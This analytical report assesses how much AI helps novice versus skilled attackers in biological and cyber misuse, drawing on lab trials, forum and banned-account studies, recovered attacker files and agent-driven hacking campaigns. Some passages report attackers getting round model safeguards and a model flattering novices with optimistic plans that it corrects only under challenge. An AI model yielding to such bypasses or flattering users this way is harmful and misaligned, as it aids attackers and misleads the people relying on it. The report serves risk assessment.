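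In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more broadly against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse, since some misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives their argument some support. Far more novices succeeded at growing cells than the trial's researchers had expected, and the researchers had thought people usually learned this skill from a mentor.

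### The models have improved since

Both studies used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly worded questions better. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 by itself scored 58% on the virology troubleshooting test where novices with AI scored 28%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older test questions are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

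Trials of chatbots also can't measure two effects of AI agents. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can run some biological design software by themselves. This lets people use software they couldn't have operated on their own, and lets experts test far more designs than before.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Cost is one likely reason. The original took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to an account by one of the researchers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. At that speed, the models tested will usually be out of date by the time the results are published.

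### Trials with trained biologists

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that, as of mid-2025, AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The closest published figures come from Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, in which small groups wrote plans for one part of the process. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people with the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much.

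But a plan's score doesn't measure its chance of success. Someone whose plan is 63% correct may be no closer to carrying it out than someone whose plan is 25% correct, if each missing part would cause failure. Nobody has shown that AI doubles or triples the number of people who succeed at the physical work, though Amodei's figure may turn out to be right.

A trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, now mostly of historical interest, compared two levels of expertise directly. Fifty biology experts with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about biological threats, half of each group with GPT-4 and half without. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts had a special version of the model that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public one, so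 the difference may have nothing to do with expertise.

In April 2026, Anthropic described newer trials it had run for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan. Graders checked the plans for 18 errors, any one of which would make a plan fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete plan, and the best one had two fatal errors.

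Until models make almost no fatal errors, that improvement mostly helps people who can find the errors that remain. A novice whose plan has four fatal errors fails just as surely as one whose plan has seven, but a specialist who can spot and fix the last four has saved a lot of work.

When the model worked without a person, it averaged 4.0 errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The biologists' training therefore seems to have added little to the model's performance on this task. In another exercise, ten similar biologists used the model to develop a more open-ended plan, and none produced one that graders considered both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Specialists working with the model consistently produced plans they considered largely feasible, and Anthropic called the model "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities". The contrast suggests that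 specialist knowledge still mattered, but the specialists rated their own plans, while outside graders judged the biologists' plans.

By September the gap looked smaller. Anthropic gave five teams 16 hours with Mythos 5.1 to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI. The two teams with relevant specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell which was which, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are far too few to establish much, and no comparison group worked without AI, so we can't tell how far apart the teams would have been without it. All of the biologists also had doctorates, so the exercise doesn't show that an amateur could keep up.

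The same tests gave some evidence that knowledge still helps. Mythos 5.1 tended to present optimistic plans and correct them only when somebody objected. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Transformer reported in early 2026 that in exercises by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and judging plans poorly.

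The newest results, from November 2026, are for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes Anthropic's findings, reports that a team of specialists submitted the highest-rated work, though no submission had yet scored above three out of ten for feasibility. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

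That is a large gain in speed if the estimate is right, and it went to people who were already trained. Anthropic expected something similar, judging in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it didn't think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons. But graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken are a poor substitute for a control group working without AI. There also seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps trained biologists with hands-on laboratory work, the measurement most relevant to concerns about capable actors.

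### When AI narrows skill gaps at work

Studies of ordinary jobs have much larger samples. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved by around a third, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was trained on conversations that included those of the best agents, so it could suggest their methods to everyone else.

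Programmers showed a similar pattern in three field experiments with almost 5,000 developers. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers who used an AI coding tool completed about 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained more. By contrast, Joel Becker and colleagues found that 16 very experienced developers, working on software they knew well, took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

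Participants in the biology exercises could also be badly wrong about how much AI helped them. Seven of nine participants told Anthropic that the crop-disease task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1.

Two older experiments, both with GPT-4, show that the ranking of who gains most can reverse. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, below-average consultants improved by 43% and above-average ones by 17%. On a task chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

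The other experiment gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either an AI adviser or an ordinary business guide. Nicholas Otis and colleagues found no average effect on business performance, because gains of 15–20% among owners who were already doing well offset losses of 8–10% among those who were doing badly. The figures vary between versions of the paper. A support agent can usually send a suggested reply as it stands, but a shopkeeper has to choose which problem to ask about, decide whether the advice suits the business and then carry it out.

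AI tends to narrow skill gaps when its output is good enough to use directly, and to widen them when users have to judge the output themselves. Fast feedback can make up for poor judgement. A beginner who sees at once that a program doesn't run can ask for another version, whereas a mistake in a laboratory may take weeks to show. This may be one reason to expect low-skill actors to gain more in some kinds of computer crime than in biology, though so far AI seems to have mostly helped cybercriminals who were already skilled.

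The reliability of the advice can also change who gains. Suppose a project needs ten correct decisions in a row and the AI's advice on each is right 80% of the time. A novice who always follows the advice will get all ten right about 11% of the time. An expert who corrects half of the errors will succeed about 35% of the time. If the advice becomes 98% reliable, the novice's chance rises to 82% and the expert's to 90%.

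The expert's advantage falls from more than threefold to about 10%, and the novice gains more than the expert from the better model, even in absolute terms. Findings from mid-2025 models that AI favoured people with knowledge could therefore be correct but a poor guide to 2026. However, the example covers only decisions, not practical skill.

### Motive, secrecy and patience

No trial tests participants who want to hurt people. Active Site's volunteers didn't need to work in secret, and the organisation paid them by the hour, offered a bonus for finishing and gave them everything they needed. An attacker has to obtain equipment without attracting attention, and risks prison. Fear of arrest might make someone rush, skip a test or give up.

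Secrecy could also make AI more valuable, because an attacker who can't ask a colleague for help can still ask a chatbot. The trial partly reproduced this isolation, since participants couldn't send emails or post questions online. But they also couldn't study at home, whereas a real attacker could study at home, take a course or recruit a friend with the right training. So the trial may overstate what attackers can do in some respects and understate it in others.

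The trial lasted eight weeks, which is long for an experiment but less time than a serious attack would take. Even with pay and a fixed timetable, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Nobody knows how many would have continued for a year without pay or supervision.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of harmless tasks usually measure the average gain for typical users, while the danger may come from the greatest gain a determined person can achieve. Researchers could get closer to measuring that by recruiting volunteers who have already finished a long, difficult project alone and comparing their gain from AI with everyone else's.

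## Forum posts, banned accounts and recorded intrusions

Many cybercriminals have left records of their AI use: posts on forums, requests in chatbot makers' logs, and sometimes their own files on unprotected servers. Two large studies of such records seem to conflict. A study of forums found that AI mostly helps people who are already skilled, while a study of banned accounts found that skill is a poor predictor of who uses AI most dangerously.

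### What forum members report

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the researchers read over 20,000 more.

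The sample combined randomly chosen threads with others that a language model picked for their relevance to AI coding. On their own, the model's picks would have made AI coding look like a major subject on the forums. The model put fewer than 3% of the threads it classified in that category, and about a fifth of those were about something else.

People who could already program found chatbots useful for routine work, such as fixing errors they would once have looked up. Much of this work was for ordinary jobs or hobbies. Beginners had more trouble, because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask for next. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability. They found many requests for free access to "Dark AI" chatbots, which sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but hardly any reports that these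 chatbots had helped anyone. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere.

One reason is that beginners already had better options than AI. Ready-made tools circulate on the forums, and cybercrime-as-a-service lets a customer pay someone else to run them, so AI has to improve on a cheap product that already works. Programming is also a fairly small part of the business. A criminal with good code still has to find customers, collect money and avoid detection, and may fail at any of these. The AI models' safeguards helped too. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week.

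Learning to commit cybercrime is also social. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers valued company and a place in the community as much as the knowledge. Some were annoyed when chatbots filled the forums with posts, because they wanted to talk to other people. Experienced members mocked beginners who showed off attack tools written by AI. A chatbot that explains a technique still can't give someone a reputation or introduce them to a partner they can trust.

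Malicious actors adopted AI mainly for schemes that already depended on volume, including spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. Many of these schemes earned only a few hundred dollars a week, and some became less profitable as more people copied them. If people are competing for the same victims, a tool that doubles everyone's output won't double their income.

The first version of the paper appeared in March 2026, and a later one adds posts up to July. In those months AI coding became normal on the forums, as it did in the software industry. The number of new threads that matched the search rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000, if the two samples are comparable. The search terms also match many unrelated threads, because they include words such as "model" and "prompt". Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced that they had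 finished a project with AI, then found that nobody would pay for it.

In a University of Edinburgh summary from May 2026, Ben Collier, one of the researchers, gave industry the message "Don't panic yet". He was more worried about companies and individuals adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little effort or skill. Such systems would help low-skill actors without making them more skilled.

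The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses professional groups that work in private. Someone with a profitable method might also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that when a method works, people usually start to sell guides and tools for it, and the study found very little of this. That argument is good for methods that are easier to sell than to use, but weaker for AI agents. Someone whose agent does the work and fixes its own mistakes has less reason to ask a forum for help, so the people AI helps most may be the least likely to post.

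### The accounts Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Two-thirds of the users had sought help developing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into.

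Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user wanted, and the observed or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts rather than multiplying them so that a zero in one wouldn't cancel out the others. For example, someone with clear intent who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 90, 90 and 0. If the parts counted equally, these scores would average 60, whereas multiplying them would give 0.

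This makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means the score doesn't measure successful attacks. A beginner who accidentally produces something dangerous can get a substantial score without wanting to hurt anyone. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Part of this rise could come from selection, since Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts and the analysts picked those with enough detail to classify. Someone who uses AI throughout an intrusion probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one piece of code. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

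Selection and detection could explain the whole rise only if accounts with higher scores had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, but not impossible for a company that was improving its detectors. The higher-risk share would also have risen, without anybody becoming more dangerous, if many low-risk users had moved to other companies' models.

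Better models could also raise the scores, because the score includes the model's contribution. The same person could make the same request in both halves of the year and get much more help the second time. That would be real uplift, but it wouldn't mean that a new kind of offender had arrived. The cut-off also makes the change look dramatic. If scores follow a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would move the share from 33% to 56%.

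The finding about skill needs even more caution. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the score and found that its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the remaining variation. They concluded that the people who get the most uplift aren't necessarily the most sophisticated.

But the remaining score combines impact with the model's contribution, and skill may affect these in opposite ways, since a skilled attacker may do more damage while needing less from the model. If skill had a correlation of 0.6 with impact and −0.2 with the model's contribution, its correlation with their sum would be 0.28, assuming the two parts are independent and have equal variance. The published figure is therefore compatible with skill mattering a lot for harm. The study also doesn't estimate what each person could have done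 without Claude, so it can't measure uplift as a trial does.

In the second half of the year, more people with low or middling skill asked for help during live operations, whereas earlier they had mostly asked for help with preparation. This is more worrying because someone asking for help from inside a network has usually got further than someone still writing a program, though they may not have achieved their goal.

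### How both findings can be true

Hughes and colleagues studied who in a broad criminal community finds AI useful, while Guru and colleagues looked only at people already using AI for attacks and asked which of them were most worrying.

Suppose a community has 1,000 skilled members and 9,000 novices, and AI is useful for attacks to 40% of the skilled members (400 people) and 2% of the novices (180 people). A study of the whole community would correctly report that AI mainly helps the skilled, who are 20 times as likely to benefit. But if AI carries out most of each attack for all 580 people it helps, a study of only those people could correctly report that skill hardly matters.

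The balance between novice and skilled beneficiaries could also change quickly. If the share of novices who benefit rose from 2% to 10%, 900 novices would benefit, more than twice the number of skilled beneficiaries. Most forum posts would still come from novices who had not benefited from AI. Neither study measures the share who succeed.

The tools also differed. Until 2026, most forum members who discussed AI coding were copying answers from a chatbot, while 80% of the banned users had Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs by itself. Timing probably explains less of the disagreement, because the later forum posts extend past the end of Anthropic's study and still show beginners struggling.

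In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a third study, based on records that attackers had left on computers. The table compares the three studies.

| Study | People covered | What it records | People it probably misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open cybercrime forums | What they say about AI | Professionals who work in private, and people who no longer need a forum |
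| Guru and colleagues | Banned Claude users | How concerning their use of Claude was | Users of other models, and those who avoided detection |
| Talos | Attackers whose AI files Talos recovered | What they asked for and built | Attackers who protected or deleted their files |

### The files attackers left behind

Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices could make working malware, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Skilled users built much more capable systems.

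One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write a tool for denial-of-service attacks. The model eventually began refusing to help, but only after it had written the basic tool. The person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, however, and could probably have found another tool without the model.

At the other extreme, a toolkit ran several campaigns over months and broke into organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, with nobody intervening during an attack. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents. Someone had to design that division, so the lack of human effort during the attacks doesn't mean they required no skill.

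Talos judged skill partly from what people asked and partly from what they built, which makes its conclusion somewhat circular. If analysts call people sophisticated because their systems are impressive, sophisticated people will seem to build impressive systems. This mistake will become easier to make as AI gets better at producing polished work. The cases also don't show how many novices succeeded or failed.

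Several of the people in the files were between novice and expert. One understood bulk email very well but had limited programming skills. AI built and ran a platform for him that held tens of millions of contact records. The AI also made many mistakes, and email authentication stayed broken throughout the recorded period. Because he knew the business, he often noticed when the results looked wrong and told the AI to fix them, whereas a complete beginner might have believed the figures.

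Another operator, a French speaker, could run an intrusion but was a weaker developer, and used AI to help turn published research into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system's list of possible targets had 9,180 entries, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them. That success rate, about 0.6%, is poor, but it still gave one person dozens of victims.

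These people resemble the science graduates who account for most of the added attacks in Righetti's model, who know enough to use AI's help but not enough to manage without it. In cybercrime, too, people with intermediate skills might gain the most from AI, and dividing actors into only low-skill and capable groups hides them. They already know how to make money from a crime, and AI does the programming for them.

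Some of the cases show very little uplift. One operator, whose authorisation was unclear, had AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website without finding one that worked. Another secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines at once. He used AI to manage his servers, but the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the software behind the crime. A list of criminals who use AI would include him even if AI had made no difference to his mining.

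Talos also disagrees with Hughes and colleagues about safeguards. Forum members found them a serious obstacle, but most people in the recovered files got around them with simple methods. Both reports may be accurate. Someone who gives up after a refusal may complain on a forum but leaves no large project for investigators to find, so files from finished projects overrepresent people who got the help they wanted. A Spanish-speaking attacker who met refusals switched to a model without safeguards, then took data on more than 1,300 users of an app. Refusals may therefore stop many casual users but only delay persistent ones.

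### From a ransomware seller to a hundred breaches

Three well-known cases show what AI has added for different kinds of attacker. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone in Britain was charging $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The seller apparently couldn't build or repair the difficult parts without Claude. This is probably the clearest example of AI letting a low-skill actor make something they couldn't have made before.

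How much harm it added is less clear. A seller harms people only if customers use the product, and those customers could already buy ransomware from others. If nine in ten of them would have done so, only a tenth of their attacks would be additional. A new seller might still add harm by cutting prices or offering ransomware that defenders don't recognise.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 involved much more capable people. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. Critics cited by Hughes and colleagues pointed to the high failure rate and doubted that the efficiency gain mattered. But a spy agency can learn a great deal from a single successful intrusion, and according to Guru and colleagues the victims included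 government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as each of dozens of accounts with medium scores. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the software the group built around Claude, which let the AI move an operation from one stage to the next by itself. They describe this as a shift from technical skill to orchestration, but building such software also takes technical skill, and few people seem to have had that skill in 2025.

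Within a year, anyone could download software that did something similar. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Cairn, a free platform for coordinating AI agents. Cairn's author says it was not meant for hacking. Starting on 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, and in about three weeks they got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, estimated that the AI cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in.

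A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours. At that pace, a person working full-time would have needed more than a year for the successes alone, and many more years for the failures. Anyone working by hand would have given up on most of these sites. A shortage of time seems to have limited the criminals who breached Uber, and agents largely remove that limit.

Low cost also changes which victims are worth attacking. If a professional's time is worth $500 a day and a break-in takes three days, a target has to be worth more than $1,500. If the break-in costs $50, a small shop becomes a sensible target. The number of victims could then rise a lot while the average harm per victim falls.

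The breaches in this case may have been fairly minor. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. By contrast, a campaign that the security company Gambit documented in September hit only 25 companies but stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Counting breaches alone would make the first campaign look four times as serious.

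The Chinese-speaking hacker's level of skill is unknown. Their instructions to the agents ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and a beginner could have written something that short. But the instructions also outlined preferred tactics, so the hacker probably knew something about the subject. The agents came up with the techniques that impressed Fagerland, so those techniques are not evidence of the hacker's ability.

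Fagerland found about two dozen copies of the same platform in malicious use, and Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports at least three separate attackers. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes another campaign, in which Chinese-speaking attackers gained access or data at ten of at least 19 organisations. That is about half, compared with about 8% for the hacker who tried 1,200 sites. Free software doesn't produce the same results for everyone, and these attackers may have been more skilled or chosen their targets more carefully.

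### New offenders or busier ones?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited the same kinds of weakness as before, but they worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less. Good basic security would have stopped nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

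That description fits volume uplift better than a leap in ability. It is also consistent with NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), in which the agency expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not to change their goals. Cheap tools can still bring in new attackers, though, by letting people use techniques that professionals have long used but that they never could.

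As with terrorism, a rise in AI-assisted attacks may only mean that more attackers now use AI. Three weeks before the November announcement, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen a surge in the discovery of software weaknesses but no corresponding rise in their exploitation. Attackers may have been changing their methods before launching more attacks, or the data may have lagged by a few weeks.

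Japan's figures are better evidence of a real increase, because they count breaches whether or not the attacker used AI. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). The daily rate rose about eightfold or more. Investigators think that many of the breaches involved AI. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes one AI-assisted campaign against the country, and the hacker who used Cairn also targeted Japanese shopping sites.

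Even so, very few people could have caused the increase. At the spring rate, Japan would have had at most about 105 reports in those 16 days, which leaves roughly 725 to explain. The hacker in the Reuters story broke into about 75 companies every 16 days. Ten people working at that rate could account for the whole increase, but so could several hundred newcomers with two or three victims each, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell which happened. One flaw in widely used software, or a change in how readily companies report breaches, could also cause a sudden jump.

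The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Attacks on power or water supplies could do far more harm than a breach of a product support site, so the warning concerns the severity of attacks as well as their number. In an earlier alert, which Martin mentions, the FBI said that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the free attack tools. Low-skill and capable actors are therefore getting the same software at about the same time.

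The evidence from autumn 2026 points more clearly to greater output per attacker than to many new attackers. The campaign with more than 100 victims shows how much one person can now do, while nobody seems to have published a count of first-time offenders. But that is partly because output is much easier to see. A company knows when someone has broken into its website, but usually not whether the intruder had done it before.

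Police records could help to show whether AI is drawing in new people. If it is, a growing share of suspects should have no history of computer crime. But newcomers would be overrepresented among the people who get caught. The NCSC says that current attack agents are fairly easy to detect, and a skilled operator is more likely to know how to hide them.

Some new offenders may already be skilled. From mid-2025, Hughes and colleagues saw growing anxiety on the forums about AI taking programming jobs, and some members reported that freelance work had dried up. They think layoffs could push experienced developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may turn out to be AI's largest effect on the criminal underground. AI would then have increased the motive for crime among people who already had the skills.

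## Expert estimates and the attackers that safety frameworks have in mind

Some attacks are too rare for analysts to estimate their risk from past cases, and trials can only test AI models that already exist. Analysts therefore often use expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists for numbers and ranges and then combine the answers. In a Delphi study, a common form of elicitation, the experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again.

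### From test scores to attacks

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to do this for AI and cyberattacks. Each of their nine models describes one kind of attacker and one kind of target. They took the attacker classes from a RAND scale of operational capacity (OC).

| Class | Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email |
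| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data for extortion; selling stolen access |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small and large companies |
| OC4 | A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of smaller and larger electricity companies |
| OC5 | The top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

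Each model splits the attack into steps taken from a standard catalogue of 14 tactics. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. For ransomware against a small company, the estimates without AI were:

- 60% for getting in
- 50% for running malicious code
- 70% for gaining an administrator's powers
- 65% for moving through the network
- 80% for deploying the ransomware
- about 30% for getting paid

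Multiplying these chances gives an overall chance of success of about 3.3%. If AI raised the first two to 90%, the overall chance would be 8.8%. Even perfect technical skill would raise it only to 30%, because payment depends mostly on the victim's finances, backups and insurance. A competent gang's chance of success can therefore rise about ninefold at most. Any larger increase in harm has to come from more gangs, more attempts or more damage per attack.

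Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks to account for AI. Cybench consists of security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. The experts imagined an AI that could solve a given task and everything easier, then estimated each number in the risk model again. With these estimates, anyone can convert a new AI model's test results into an estimate of risk, even if no criminal has used it yet.

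The conversion is unreliable because solving an encryption puzzle is weak evidence of whether an AI can extort money from a company, and several of the experts found it hard to generalise from one to the other. The risk models also assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards.

### Estimates by class of attacker

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they rated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by simulating five different specialists. When both groups rated the same scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated estimates may therefore be too low, and nobody knows whether they are equally low for every class.

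According to the estimates, the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for the amateur committing invoice fraud, since AI could already research victims and write personalized emails. Beyond that, there was no clear pattern by class.

Expected losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI might slow skilled teams down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates had, which lowers the average when a distribution is very skewed. The fall is therefore probably at least partly an artefact, and human experts might well have expected losses to rise in both scenarios.

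The human experts gave reasons why weaker ransomware gangs might gain more at some steps of an attack. For example, AI could help them run malicious code on a victim's computers, which stronger gangs already do well. One objection was that any established gang must already have this skill. Another was that weaker gangs may carry out few of the attacks. Eight sellers account for 80% of the offers of access to hacked networks, and ransomware attacks are probably concentrated among a few gangs in a similar way.

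That second objection matters a lot for the total number of successful attacks. Suppose 20 strong gangs carry out 800 attacks a year and succeed in 20% of them, while 180 weak gangs carry out 200 and succeed in 5%. If AI doubles the weak gangs' success rate, the average rate across gangs rises by about 70%, from 6.5% to 11%. But the number of successful attacks rises by only about 6%, from 170 to 180.

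The experts also disagreed about whether AI would create new gangs. Some thought the hardest part of joining the business is getting established criminals to accept you. One ransomware group, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware.

Even the "weaker" gangs in this discussion are teams of about ten professionals, so the experts' reasoning doesn't apply to amateurs. The method also can't easily represent an amateur who gains an entirely new ability. Murray and colleagues left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They explain that the number of such attacks starts at zero, so multiplying it would still give zero. The models therefore provide very little evidence about the possibility that worries Amodei most.

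### Whether attackers will use it

A capable AI model adds no risk if attackers have no reason to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that test scores therefore measure only part of a model's risk. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

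The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. Studies had shown that language models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Another count of phishing fell suddenly when a provider of free web addresses shut down. This suggests that scammers were short of web addresses rather than well-written emails. Some scammers may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them.

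This is in tension with the estimates above, in which email fraud by amateurs had the largest increase. (Swanda worked on both papers.) The two don't quite contradict each other, since invoice fraud takes more research and more careful writing than mass phishing. But the simulated experts may have made the mistake that Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe, by assuming that attackers must lack whatever AI does well.

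Their evidence is also old. They acknowledged that adoption might simply be gradual, and the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 suggests that it was. Their argument is still useful for comparing attackers. An amateur will adopt a tool that hides the technical details, while a professional will put up with a difficult one if it saves enough money. Tools with the same test score can therefore be used a lot by one group and hardly at all by the other.

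### Forecasts of biological risk

The best-known forecast for biological attacks is a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Respondents estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to about 0.4%.

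Most of the experts didn't expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030. Tests in spring 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so before the survey was published.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the experts may have assumed that AI would have improved in many other ways by the time it passed the test. Also, while these experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a test, the people surveyed before the Active Site trial overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory.

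The fivefold increase is similar to the sevenfold increase in Righetti's model, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates depend on the judgement of a small community working from the same few cases. The survey's main question also doesn't distinguish epidemics caused by novices from those caused by experts.

### Novices and experts in the companies' frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. For biological and chemical weapons, the thresholds often specify whom the model would help.

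| Framework | Help for less skilled people | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": people with basic relevant training could make known threats | "Critical": an expert could make a highly dangerous new threat, or AI could do all the work itself |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | People with, for example, a science degree could make and use known types of weapon | Expert-backed teams could make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes |
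| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources could cause severe additional harm | No separate threshold |

OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework, but the earlier version required safeguards before the release of a "High" model and also during the development of a "Critical" one. Anthropic treats its lower threshold as a reason to block dangerous answers with automatic filters and to protect the model from theft. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, Google DeepMind requires a review of whether its safeguards are adequate.

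OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's science graduate are closer to the middle group in Righetti's model than to Amodei's disturbed loner. AI would probably enable the loner later than the middle group.

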